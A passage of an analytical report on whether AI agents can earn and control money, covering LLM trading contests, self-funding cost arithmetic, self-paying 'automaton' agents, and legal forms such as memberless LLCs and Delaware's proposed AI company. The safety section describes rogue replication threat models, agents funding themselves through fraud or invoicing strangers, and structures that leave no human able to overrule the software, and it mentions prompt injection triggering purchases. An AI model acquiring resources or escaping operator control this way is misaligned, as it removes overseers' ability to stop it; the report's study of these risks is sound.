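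*t* = *S* × √*T*,

where *S* is the yearly Sharpe ratio and *T* is the number of years observed. A trader without skill has about a 2% chance of reaching a *t* of 2. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, it takes four years to get there. Over long periods, the US share market has had a ratio of perhaps 0.4, which would take 25 years.

Other tests have run longer than Alpha Arena but are still short by this standard. *When Agents Trade* (2025) covers the first two months of Agent Market Arena, where several agents trade daily on live market data. StockBench, a test with $100,000 of simulated capital and 20 large US stocks, covers four months, according to Neurohive's *Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Ins*.

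| Test | Length | Yearly Sharpe ratio needed for a *t* of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | 2 weeks | 10.2 |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 9.3 |
| University of Hong Kong | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months | 4.9 |
| StockBench | 4 months | 3.5 |

Leverage doesn't shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck, because doubling every position doubles the swings as well as the average gain. The fastest conventional bots shorten it by making huge numbers of small trades whose results are almost independent. Reviewing the same position repeatedly doesn't add independent trades, so Claude was still making one bet when it reviewed its Bitcoin position 443 times.

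Even a *t* of 2 is too low a standard for the best of many traders. If the 32 accounts in Season 1.5 had belonged to independent traders without skill, the chance that at least one reached it would have been 52%. *LiveOption* (2026) corrected for this problem when it compared models at trading options, contracts whose value can change much faster than the price of the underlying shares. Only the widest gap between models, in trades around company earnings reports, remained statistically significant after the correction. In every task, the typical attempt lost money.

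### Testing on a past that the model has read about

Since a live test takes years, researchers often run a strategy on old prices, which is called backtesting. A backtest can cover a decade in an afternoon, but a language model's training data may include what happened in that decade. For example, a model tested in 2026 on prices from March 2020 has already been trained on text about the crash and the recovery that followed. If it buys near the bottom, it may be relying on that text rather than predicting the recovery from the information available at the time.

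The test can also give the agent information about the future. Suppose a company announces good results at 5 p.m., an hour after the stock exchange closes. If the test matches news to prices by date, the agent can read the announcement and buy at that day's closing price. An agent with web search may also find articles published after the date being simulated. Testing only on the months since a model's training ended avoids the memory problem, but leaves too little data to tell skill from luck.

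In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tried to prevent these leaks. The test releases each headline only after the minute of its publication, and runs each period with the names visible and with them hidden. It then subtracts the return due to the market and to common investing styles to get alpha, the gain from trading itself. None of the 91 runs, which covered six models, had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to those styles explained a median of 78% of the return.

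Short runs can easily miss a small alpha, so the other comparisons are more informative. The agents' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sector. The agents bought the companies with the most positive news, but earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. They did follow instructions well. One rule about holding cash cut the share of a GPT-based agent's money held in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. Wang concludes that people should supply the trading idea and let the agent carry it out, which would make the agent more like a conventional bot.

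Trading costs can halve a strategy's Sharpe ratio. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, cites a one-year reproduction of the TradingAgents system on five stocks, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before trading costs and 0.22 after them. Reaching a *t*-statistic of 2 would take about 22 years at the higher ratio and about 83 at the lower one. Many backtests also assume that every order is filled completely at the closing price. Delays and partially filled orders hurt some strategies more than others, so *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) tested twelve strategies on the same simulated prices under six sets of assumptions about how orders are filled.

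### Prediction markets

Prediction markets avoid the memory problem, because people bet on events that haven't happened yet. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tests language models on both Polymarket and US shares, using live data.

To make money, a model has to be more accurate than the price, which already reflects what other bettors know. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance is 65%. A model that estimates this chance correctly and buys makes an average of 5 cents per contract before fees. It would need around 360 independent bets like this to reach a *t*-statistic of 2. Some prediction markets settle within days, so researchers could identify a skilled agent much sooner there than in the stock market. But bets on one election or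 one football league are often related, so 360 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent bets.

Polymarket also took bets on Alpha Arena. Three days before the first season ended, a contract that paid out if Grok finished last cost 1 cent. Ross used a statistical model to estimate the chance at 9%, so he spent $1 on contracts that would have paid $100. Grok did not finish last, and Ross lost the bet. His estimate implied a 91% chance of losing, so the loss is hardly evidence that his model was wrong.

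Language models have some forecasting skill. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm with a fund that uses language models, tests how well they forecast company earnings when given access to filings, analysts' forecasts and web searches. ThinkAdvisor reports that in the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT predicted the direction of earnings estimates correctly 68% of the time. That could help an investor, but only if the share price doesn't already reflect the same prediction.

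### If everyone has the same trader

If a model did find a real edge, anyone could buy access to the same model. harbourfrontquant notes in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* that even the brokerage Robinhood now lets customers trade through AI agents.

Suppose a share costs $100 and a model correctly works out from a news report that it is worth $101. Each agent that buys pushes the price up by 10 cents. The first pays about $100.05 and gains 95 cents a share, the tenth gains 5 cents, and the eleventh gains nothing. If a thousand agents running on the same model place their orders at once, they push the price past $101 and most of them lose money.

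*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida. He found that agents built on similar models react to market signals in similar ways, and he warns that this could endanger the financial system. Funds that hold the same shares for the same reasons may also try to sell them at the same time.

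Differences in how agents trade wouldn't necessarily protect the edge. In Alpha Arena, models given identical prompts traded very differently, and Nof1 also found that trivial changes in wording altered a model's behavior, so a thousand customers with a thousand prompts would not all place the same order. But if the differences between their agents are mostly noise, they would partly cancel out across the thousand accounts. The agents would still share the insight that makes the trade profitable, so their combined orders would still move the price.

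An edge could last longer if it depended on something the other customers lacked, such as private data, lower fees or a better harness. Azhang made a similar argument to Bloomberg, saying that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have a chance. He has a commercial reason to think so, since his company is developing a platform for building trading agents, but his own contests support at least the first part of his claim.

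### The search for a lasting profit

No public record from 2026 shows a language model trading at a profit, after costs, for long enough to rule out luck. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has followed many attempts. He writes in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (on his blog, magis) that the results so far are indistinguishable from random.

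FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* argues that language models reproduce the average of what they have read, and the average investor has no edge. This explains the overtrading fairly well. It is less convincing as a permanent limit, because models trained on ordinary people's writing now prove theorems that ordinary people can't. The greater obstacle is that a trader has to value assets more accurately than the current price does, and other traders are using better models too.

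The contests also tested models that are no longer the best. Alpha Arena's models are about a year old, and the Hong Kong trial used versions such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models might avoid some of the mistakes, such as contradicting their own exit plans. Avoiding unnecessary fees would reduce an agent's losses, but would not by itself give it a reason to expect a profit.

As Izydorczyk's title suggests, successful traders have good reason to keep their strategies secret, because others could copy them. The public record therefore probably contains a disproportionate share of failures. It is weak evidence about what hedge funds do in private, but stronger evidence about what an ordinary customer can expect from a public model and a prompt.

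Moran thinks the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with its research and its faster, cheaper trading. They probably would, but the fund's employees would supply the data, trading systems and risk limits. Measuring how much the model added would require running the same fund without it.

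## Can an agent earn enough to pay for its own computing?

Trading would be a convenient way for an agent to pay for its own computing because it requires no customers, but no language model has shown a lasting profit from it. An agent that sells something has to spend less on winning each customer than it earns from them. It also needs enough customers to cover the cost of the tokens it uses whether or not anyone buys.

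### The self-funding condition

Let *R* be an agent's sales in a month and *m* its margin, the share of each sale left after it pays for the goods. The agent is self-funding if

*mR* ≥ *T* + *U* + *P* + *K*.

Here *T* is the token cost; *U* is the cost of tools and services, including advertising; *P* is payment processor and marketplace fees; and *K* is fixed costs such as hosting or rent.

In Bottleneck Labs' September trial, each agent used about $400 of computing in 72 hours, or roughly $4,000 a month at that rate. With a margin of 80%, an agent would need $5,000 of monthly sales just to pay for its tokens. Claude Fable 5.2's customers in the Make Me a Million test paid an average of about $63, so reaching $5,000 would take about 79 sales a month. Each of Fable's businesses was on pace for about 21 a month, based on three days of sales.

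### The price of a customer

Most of *U* is spent on finding buyers. If a click on an ad costs *c*, and a share *q* of clicks leads to a purchase, each sale costs *c*/*q* in advertising. Faisal reports a share of 1.7% for Fable, which means the agent has to buy about 59 clicks for each sale. It would need only 25 at 4%, the typical share for businesses run by people.

An ad pays for itself only if the advertising cost per sale, *c*/*q*, is less than the average sale, so the most an agent can pay for a click is *q* times the average sale. For Fable, that was 1.7% of $63, or about $1.08. At 4%, the limit would have been about $2.54. The table applies the same two percentages to individual businesses in the test, counting advertising as the only cost.

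| | Average sale | Most it can pay per click at 1.7% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | At most $11 | $0.19 | $0.44 |
| All of Fable's sales | $63 | $1.08 | $2.54 |
| Rescheck Desk | $79 | $1.34 | $3.16 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | $169 | $2.87 | $6.76 |

Fable spent about $1,711 in total and got about 650 clicks, so it paid at most $2.64 per click. If nearly all the money went on ads, the revenue from even a 4% purchase rate would not quite have covered the ad spending.

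Established shops seem to get a better return on ads. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that at Google's rate of return, a click on a ChatGPT ad is worth about 26 cents to an advertiser. These figures imply that shops pay roughly 72 cents for a Google click that earns $2.45. Fable's clicks earned $1.08 each and probably cost more. Advertising in ChatGPT instead might not help, because the only account for which Rijo found a price paid $1.72 per click, nearly twice the 89 cents that an average visit earns.

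Repeat orders could raise the amount a business can afford to pay per click. A builder who needs an energy-code report for one permit will probably need another. At a 1.7% conversion rate, three $79 orders per customer would raise the limit from $1.34 to about $4.03 per click. Few people order funeral programs regularly. A three-day test counts only the first order, so it undervalues Rescheck Desk's customers much more than the funeral business's.

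An agent also has to pay for its tokens with what it earns from each click. Suppose clicks cost $1.50, the average sale is $63, the margin is 80% and 4% of clicks lead to a purchase. Each click then brings in about $2.03 after the cost of goods, which leaves 53 cents after paying for the click. To cover $133 of tokens a day, the agent would need about 250 clicks and 10 sales. If only 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, it would lose 64 cents on each click, and more customers at that rate would increase the loss.

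### What falling AI prices do to the condition

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, a cheaper model could do it for $0.0004 per question.

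Just after a model first reaches a score, the price of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. The table applies these rates to the agent that makes 53 cents a click.

| Fall in price over one year | Daily token bill | Clicks needed per day |
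|---|---|---|
| None | $133 | About 250 |
| 4.7-fold | $28 | 54 |
| 13-fold | $10 | 19 |
| 75-fold | $1.80 | 3 or 4 |

Cheaper tokens would therefore greatly help an agent that already makes money on each customer, but they would not help the agent that loses 64 cents on each click, because its loss comes from advertising. A 13-fold fall in the Stockholm café's token bill would free most of its revenue, but its few sales would still have to cover all its other costs.

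Benchmark prices may also fall faster than the cost of running a business. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article points out that real work includes retries, checks and a person who signs off on the result, and predicts that their cost will fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asks how much of the price decline comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. Probably not much does in Anthropic's case, because its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of revenue. Raising prices by about 3% would have eliminated the loss if customers had kept buying as much.

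How much computing an agent uses is a bigger uncertainty. Rijo (2026) reports that agents use nearly five times as many tokens as human users on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The cost of running frontier models also rises 3- to 18-fold each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls. If an operator always switched to the best model, a $133 daily bill could grow to between $400 and $2,400 in a year.

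Falling prices help an operator only once some model is good enough for the business, because the operator can then keep using models of that quality as they get cheaper. No model has clearly reached that level for the businesses in these trials. If one does, and prices fall at the early 75-fold rate, the first self-funding agents could be expensive to run and equally capable ones very cheap a year later.

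Advertising may get more expensive in the meantime. *Half of web requests are bots as agency CPMs climb 20%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that agencies are paying 20% more to show an ad a thousand times. Bots and AI agents now make more than half of all web requests, and agencies say bots are filling the lists of past visitors they use to target ads. An agent that buys ads targeted this way may be paying to reach other agents. If click prices also rose 20%, an agent that broke even at a 1.7% conversion rate would need slightly over 2%.

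### If rivals get the same discount

Suppose an agent uses $10 of tokens for each $63 sale, and a year later that bill falls to 77 cents. If nothing else changed, the agent would keep an extra $9.23 per sale. But its rivals would save just as much, and competition would lower prices until most of the saving went to customers, as with the freelancer who hands her work to an agent.

Rivals can also bid up the price of clicks, since Google sells its search ads by auction. With an 80% margin and a 4% purchase rate, a seller who uses $10 of tokens per sale can afford up to $1.62 per click. At 77 cents of tokens per sale, it can afford $1.99. If every seller raises its bids by the difference, the saving on tokens goes to Google. Even at the lower token cost, a newcomer with a 1.7% purchase rate could afford only 84 cents per click, so cheaper tokens wouldn't help it outbid established shops.

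An agent selling a service could face many rivals. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an Epoch AI estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. That is an upper bound, and most of them would presumably do office work or write software rather than sell things. Still, a service that any of them can provide is unlikely to keep a high price.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, which suggests that an AI company can't keep a market for long unless its models improve. A business that only rents its model has even less protection, because a competitor can rent the same one immediately.

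This argument shows that easy profits should disappear, but it doesn't rule out agents that fund themselves. If no sellers in a market can cover their costs, some leave until the rest can charge enough to stay. An agent also needs less income than a person. A freelancer who clears $300 a month has to find other work, but an agent with $300 left after paying for its computing can keep running indefinitely. Competition might therefore produce many agents that barely cover their costs and make almost nothing for their operators.

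To keep more than that, a seller needs something that rivals can't get by renting the same model. In the click calculation, the most obvious advantage is a trusted name, which can raise the purchase rate from 1.7% to 4% without any change to the product. Exclusive data can also protect a seller's profit margin. An agent with years of a city's rejected permit applications could write better reports than one with only the public rules, though its operator would probably have to supply the applications. Andon Labs pushed agents to look for this kind of advantage by requiring them to sell something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

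Speed protects the margins of the fastest trading firms, but they have to keep spending to stay ahead. Among sellers that all run on language models, same-day delivery is unlikely to remain an advantage for long. Capital may be the most useful advantage for a newcomer because it lets a business buy in bulk and survive the months it takes to collect reviews, although some of the resulting profit is a return on the capital.

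### Agents that must pay or stop

Some projects require agents to pay for their own computing. The best known is Automaton, an open-source agent that Conway Research published in February 2026. Its creator, Sigil Wen, defines an automaton as an agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. The second line of his definition is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The agent pays for its server and its model from a crypto wallet, usually in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to stay worth a dollar.

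In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of these agents were running. He said they were trying to make money on prediction markets and by selling software subscriptions, and were using up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. All of these claims come from the founder, and the last describes spending. They are evidence of demand for Conway's servers, but do not show that the agents cover their costs.

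*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, is a first-person account from an agent called Fortune Cat, which says it has run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and pays for its own computing. Running that long proves that the wallet had money in it, but the money may have come from the person who set up the agent rather than from customers. Checking this would require a record of who sent each payment and what they received for it. No automaton's operator appears to have published such a record.

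A benchmark called ClawWork applies a similar rule to office work. Each agent gets $10 and 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, with instructions to survive. Reliable Data Engineering's *An AI Agent Made $19,915 in 8 Hours* (2026) describes the best result, nearly $2,500 an hour. These earnings are credits from ClawWork, not payments from clients, and because ClawWork also supplies the tasks, agents don't have to find customers.

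Even a profitable agent can fail under a rule like Automaton's, because sales are irregular and bills are not. Suppose an agent's average daily surplus is *μ*, the standard deviation of its daily results is *σ*, and it starts with a reserve of *B*. The chance that it ever runs out of money is roughly

*e*^(−2*μB*/*σ*²).

If the agent makes $5 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $60, it has a 43% chance of running out of money with a $300 reserve and a less than 2% chance with $1,500. Its survival depends partly on how much money it was given, even though it is equally good at business in both cases. Delayed payments add to the risk, because payment processors often hold a new seller's first earnings for a week or more, while a server bill may be due immediately.

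Copying itself would be even harder for such an agent. Saving $5 a day, it would need 60 days to save $300 for a copy, and the copy might then compete with it for the same customers.

### Why safety researchers test for income

Researchers who study whether AI systems could escape human control want to know how close agents are to supporting themselves, because an operator can't stop a self-funding agent just by no longer paying for it. COAI Research's *Position* connects Automaton to gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence step by step as AI systems stop depending on them. Wen argues that it is safer to develop autonomous agents openly than in private.

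The current automatons run on servers supplied by Conway, which could shut them down whether or not they pay. An agent that runs on a company's closed model also needs that company to keep accepting its requests. Income would give an agent more independence if it ran on an open model and could move between hosts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests for parts of this ability with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks published in April 2025. Obtaining resources is one of the four areas it covers. The agents tested could rent computing from cloud providers but had trouble with the identity checks that banks and other companies run on customers. Such checks are among those that keep an agent from opening an account to collect money. In December 2025 the institute reported that the best models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. The tasks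 are simplified and run in controlled settings, and none requires an agent to make a profit from real customers.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that agents outside human control would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for one common kind of email fraud against companies. At the computing cost of the September trial, $200 million would keep about 4,000 agents running for a year. If prices fell 13-fold, the same amount would pay for more than 50,000. The 5% is an assumption rather than a forecast. Human criminals can use cheap models too, so competition would limit the agents' income here as well.

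Fraud or theft can therefore satisfy the self-funding condition without any business skill. If the strangers Qwen invoiced in September had paid just over 3% of the total billed, the money would have covered an average agent's computing for the whole trial. A study of business ability should count that income as zero, but a safety researcher has to include it because it would keep the server running until somebody froze the account.

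## Who owns the money an agent makes?

An agent's account belongs to a person or a company, so someone can freeze it. Under current US law, an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own money, owe tax or be a party to a contract. When an agent sells something, the income and obligations go to the person or company behind it, usually the operator.

### Who answers for an agent's promises

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets two programs form a contract without anyone looking at it. The contract binds the people or companies using the programs.

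A business can also be liable for what its software tells customers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, so the airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." He rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

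The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It never explained why it shouldn't be liable, and it cited contract terms without producing them. But California lawmakers have since moved in the same direction. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

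Sometimes nobody owns the work an agent produces. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. If an agent sells pictures that no person helped create, its operator keeps the revenue but probably can't stop others from copying the pictures.

Some states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's bill passed 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would also bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

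These laws change little for now, since AI systems were not legal persons before the laws passed. Personhood would not settle who keeps the money either, because one legal person can own another, as a lawyer quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* points out. A corporation, for example, is a legal person, but its profits belong to its shareholders.

### One payment by card, one from a wallet

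Suppose an agent buys $200 of packaging for its operator's online shop. If it pays with a company card, the bank that issued the card checks the payment against the company's balance and spending limits. If the bank approves the payment, the supplier receives the money a day or two later.

If the agent pays from a crypto wallet, the harness holds the wallet's secret key. The agent uses this key to sign a transfer of $200 in stablecoins. The blockchain's computers check that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough money, and the payment is final within seconds or minutes.

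| Step | Who can stop the card payment | Who can stop the wallet payment |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the account | The bank, if the identity check fails | Nobody |
| The agent decides to pay | The operator, through the harness | The operator, through the harness |
| The payment goes out | The bank, or the company by freezing the card | Usually nobody, once the agent has signed |
| The packaging never arrives | The company can dispute the charge | Only the supplier can send the money back |

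The operator is liable at every step on both routes. If the agent orders ten times too much packaging, the operator owes the supplier for all of it, and would struggle to call the payment unauthorized after giving the agent the card or the key. The wallet's one other safeguard is that the companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a particular address, usually at the request of a court or the police.

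Being able to spend the coins in a wallet is different from owning them. A thief who copies the key can spend coins that still belong to someone else. If the owner loses the only copy of the key, the coins are still theirs, even though nobody can spend them. An agent with a key can spend the coins but doesn't own them. Truth Terminal, the bot that became rich on paper, neither controlled nor owned its coins, because Andy Ayrey managed its wallet.

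An operator could give up control by letting the agent generate a key that no person sees. That wouldn't remove the operator's obligations. If the agent then earned $10,000, the operator would probably owe tax on it and have to pay from other funds.

### Identity checks

Most businesses that use agents to handle money do so through a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners aren't normally liable for its debts. Banks want to know who those owners are. Meow, a company that offers bank accounts for LLCs, explains in its guide *Business Banking Account for an LLC* that if one LLC owns another, the bank traces the ownership back to people. The guide also says that, by default, a single owner reports the LLC's income on their personal tax return.

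Meow advertises that agents can now do the paperwork for forming a company. Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, announced that an agent could set up an LLC and open its bank account in a single conversation. Three weeks later, Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, wrote that the agent in the same service "walks the operator through" the process and issues a card to the founder. The agent saves the founder time on paperwork, but the company still needs a founder.

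The developer Justice Conder claims that his agent, Manfred, was the first to form its own corporation autonomously, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) describes the company as an LLC with a single controller but does not identify the "responsible party" on the application for Manfred's federal tax number. The US tax authority requires nearly every business to name an individual in that role, so Manfred's application probably names a person. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that AI probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the process, Government Technology reports.

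### Payment systems built for agents

Ordinary checkout pages are designed for a person to approve the purchase. Several new systems replace that approval with proof of the agent's authority. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, compares four of them. Google's AP2 lets a seller verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets users buy from merchants inside a chat. The other two, MPP and x402, let software pay other software directly. Visa and Mastercard also give agents substitute card numbers that work only within limits the cardholder has set.

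Proof of authority doesn't guarantee that the user wanted the purchase. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* warns of prompt injection, in which text planted in a source such as a web page tricks a model into following someone else's instructions. The agent then signs a valid authorization for a purchase its user never intended, and the seller has no way to tell that this happened.

With x402, a program requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast, and the server responds with a price. The program signs a payment and sends the request again. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain. The signature proves that the payer had the wallet's key, but not who the payer was or whether an AI was involved. Agents' owners can list themselves in a public registry, but Hodge reports that most don't. x402 doesn't require a human to approve each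 payment, although CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that many wallets still prompt for approval.

Reports of how much agents spend this way differ enormously. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment in August that used the same kind of signature as x402, and found that 88% of the money went through a single service for moving coins between blockchains. Hodge counted only payments through known x402 facilitators, which came to $52.7 million from May 2025 to September 2026. He then removed wallets paying themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He estimates that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The lower figure may be too low, because his stricter test excludes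 an agent that keeps buying the same thing from one seller.

Other counts also shrink when checked. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a 30-day total of $24 million that fell to $3 million when an analyst checked the blockchain. Removing wash trades, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy, cut it to $1.6 million. a16z crypto invests in this industry, so it had little reason to publish a low number.

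Most sellers earn very little. Bitquery found that the median address receiving such payments on Base, one of the main blockchains for them, took in $2.50 in August. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers sold anything in August. About three-quarters of those with at least ten sales in July were still selling, so a small market of regular sellers exists. But many of them may be companies charging for data, and these figures don't show how many sellers are agents.

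### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has proposed a way for software to get most of the benefits of legal personhood without any change in the law. Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that Bitcoin already let software do business without a bank or a human account holder, and that a company with no members could give that software a legal form.

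*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out four steps for putting a company under software's control. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder then adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs how an LLC runs, that commits the company to act as the software decides. The founder transfers the software and any hardware it needs to the company, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and it has no members who could overrule the software or take the profits.

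The company, not the software, would be the legal person, so a law that only denies personhood to AI might not prevent this. The bills that bar AI from holding corporate office come closer to preventing it.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that some statutes define an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons," and that courts would reject an LLC without members as absurd. Bayern replies that Virginia lets an LLC start without members. He adds that a model statute used by many states gives an LLC 90 days to replace its last member, and lets the operating agreement change that period. Even if the company had to dissolve, it could keep its property and go to court while it wound up its affairs.

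Bayern seems right that the statutes allow companies without members. But a legislature that gave founders time to find a new member may not have meant to excuse them from finding one, and a judge could reasonably distinguish the two.

He also proposes two fallbacks. A founder could make two LLCs members of each other and then leave both, so that each is the other's only member. Or a company could have 1,000 members around the world and require 990 of them to agree before anyone could overrule the software. Only one state would have to accept such a structure, because states generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

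Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, objects to the consequences and has written that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern treats the dangers as a separate topic, and notes that a memberless company would still have to obey the law and that a state could dissolve it. Dissolving it might not be enough if the software kept its money in a wallet that no court could reach.

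Practical problems may matter sooner. A bank that traces a memberless company's ownership would find no human owner, so the company would probably have to rely on crypto. It would also need a lawyer, since a court can rule against a company that doesn't answer a lawsuit. Bayern suggests that the founder hire the lawyer in advance.

No memberless company run by an AI appears to be publicly documented, and no court seems to have ruled on one. Manfred's company has a controller, so it doesn't qualify. The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because operating agreements are private and easy to keep secret.

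### Delaware's alternative

Delaware is considering a form of company that an AI would manage but a person or another company would own. Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), each Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would have exactly one member, who would receive its profits and would have to be able to shut the agent down. An AIC couldn't be a member of another AIC, which would rule out Bayern's pair of companies that own each other.

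*Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) explains that an AIC's member would not be liable for the company's debts unless the member underfunded it or used it to commit fraud or willfully break the law. Officials could suspend an AIC, and the trial program would end after 30 months.

The liability shield matters most when an agent makes a serious mistake. One of Andon Labs' vending agents promised goods that would have cost about $493,000. If an AIC with $50,000 of capital did the same and its customers won in court, they would have only the $50,000 to share. The bill's main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that it's "like any limited liability company." That is true of the owner's liability for the company's debts, but a human manager who defrauds customers can be personally sued or imprisoned,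 and software can't. The draft presumes that an agent intends the foreseeable results of its acts, which would make it easier to win a case against the company but wouldn't give the company more money to pay claims.

The proposal's backers have an interest in its success. Nay's company leads the partnership that is developing it, and fees and taxes from companies already provide about a third of Delaware's revenue. The chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked the governor for documents about the plan in October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19.

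### Does it matter who keeps the surplus?

On one view, economic autonomy does not depend on ownership. The chief executive of a large corporation may own almost none of it but still decides what it sells and where it invests. By the same reasoning, if Luna found customers, chose good stock and covered every cost, it would show that it could run a shop, even if Andon Labs kept the profit.

In *Principals*, D'Souza (2026) takes the opposite view. He defines a principal as someone who takes risks under their own name, keeps the gains and bears the losses, and writes that "no AI is a principal yet." He argues that people trust a principal because a principal has something to lose. D'Souza wrote the essay for Boardy, an AI company, and predicts that AI principals will arrive in 2027. Still, his argument shows a weakness in comparing an agent to a chief executive, because a chief executive has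 a salary and a reputation and can leave for another job.

Ownership may matter less than D'Souza thinks. Nobody owns a charity's surplus, and its trustees often work for free, but they can keep the charity going because they decide how to spend the money. An agent needs the same power over at least part of what it earns. The agent described earlier makes $5 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $60. If its owner withdraws everything above a $300 reserve each day, a run of bad days will exhaust the reserve within about two months, on average. If the owner lets the reserve grow to $1,500 before taking anything out, the agent will last more than a decade on average.

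The agent owns nothing in either case, but the two cases differ in how much of its income it can use to keep running through a month when its costs exceed its earnings. An owner can let the agent use that income without giving up ownership, and can withdraw the permission at any time unless the agent alone holds the key to the funds.

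## What would count as evidence of economic autonomy?

An agent must earn income before permission to spend it matters. The trials so far measured income over different periods and left out different costs, so a profit in one would not be comparable to a profit in another. A fair test needs rules, set beforehand, for what the agent must do, what help it may have and which bills it must pay.

### The million-dollar test

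Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, made the best-known proposal. Alan Turing's 1950 test checks whether people can tell a computer's messages from a person's, and by 2023 chatbots could nearly pass it. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) suggested instead testing what an AI can get done. The AI would receive $100,000 and an instruction to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months." It would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing, though people could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. Suleyman thought an AI might pass in as little as two years. More than three years later, the fifteen businesses in the Make Me a Million test took in a total of $825.91.

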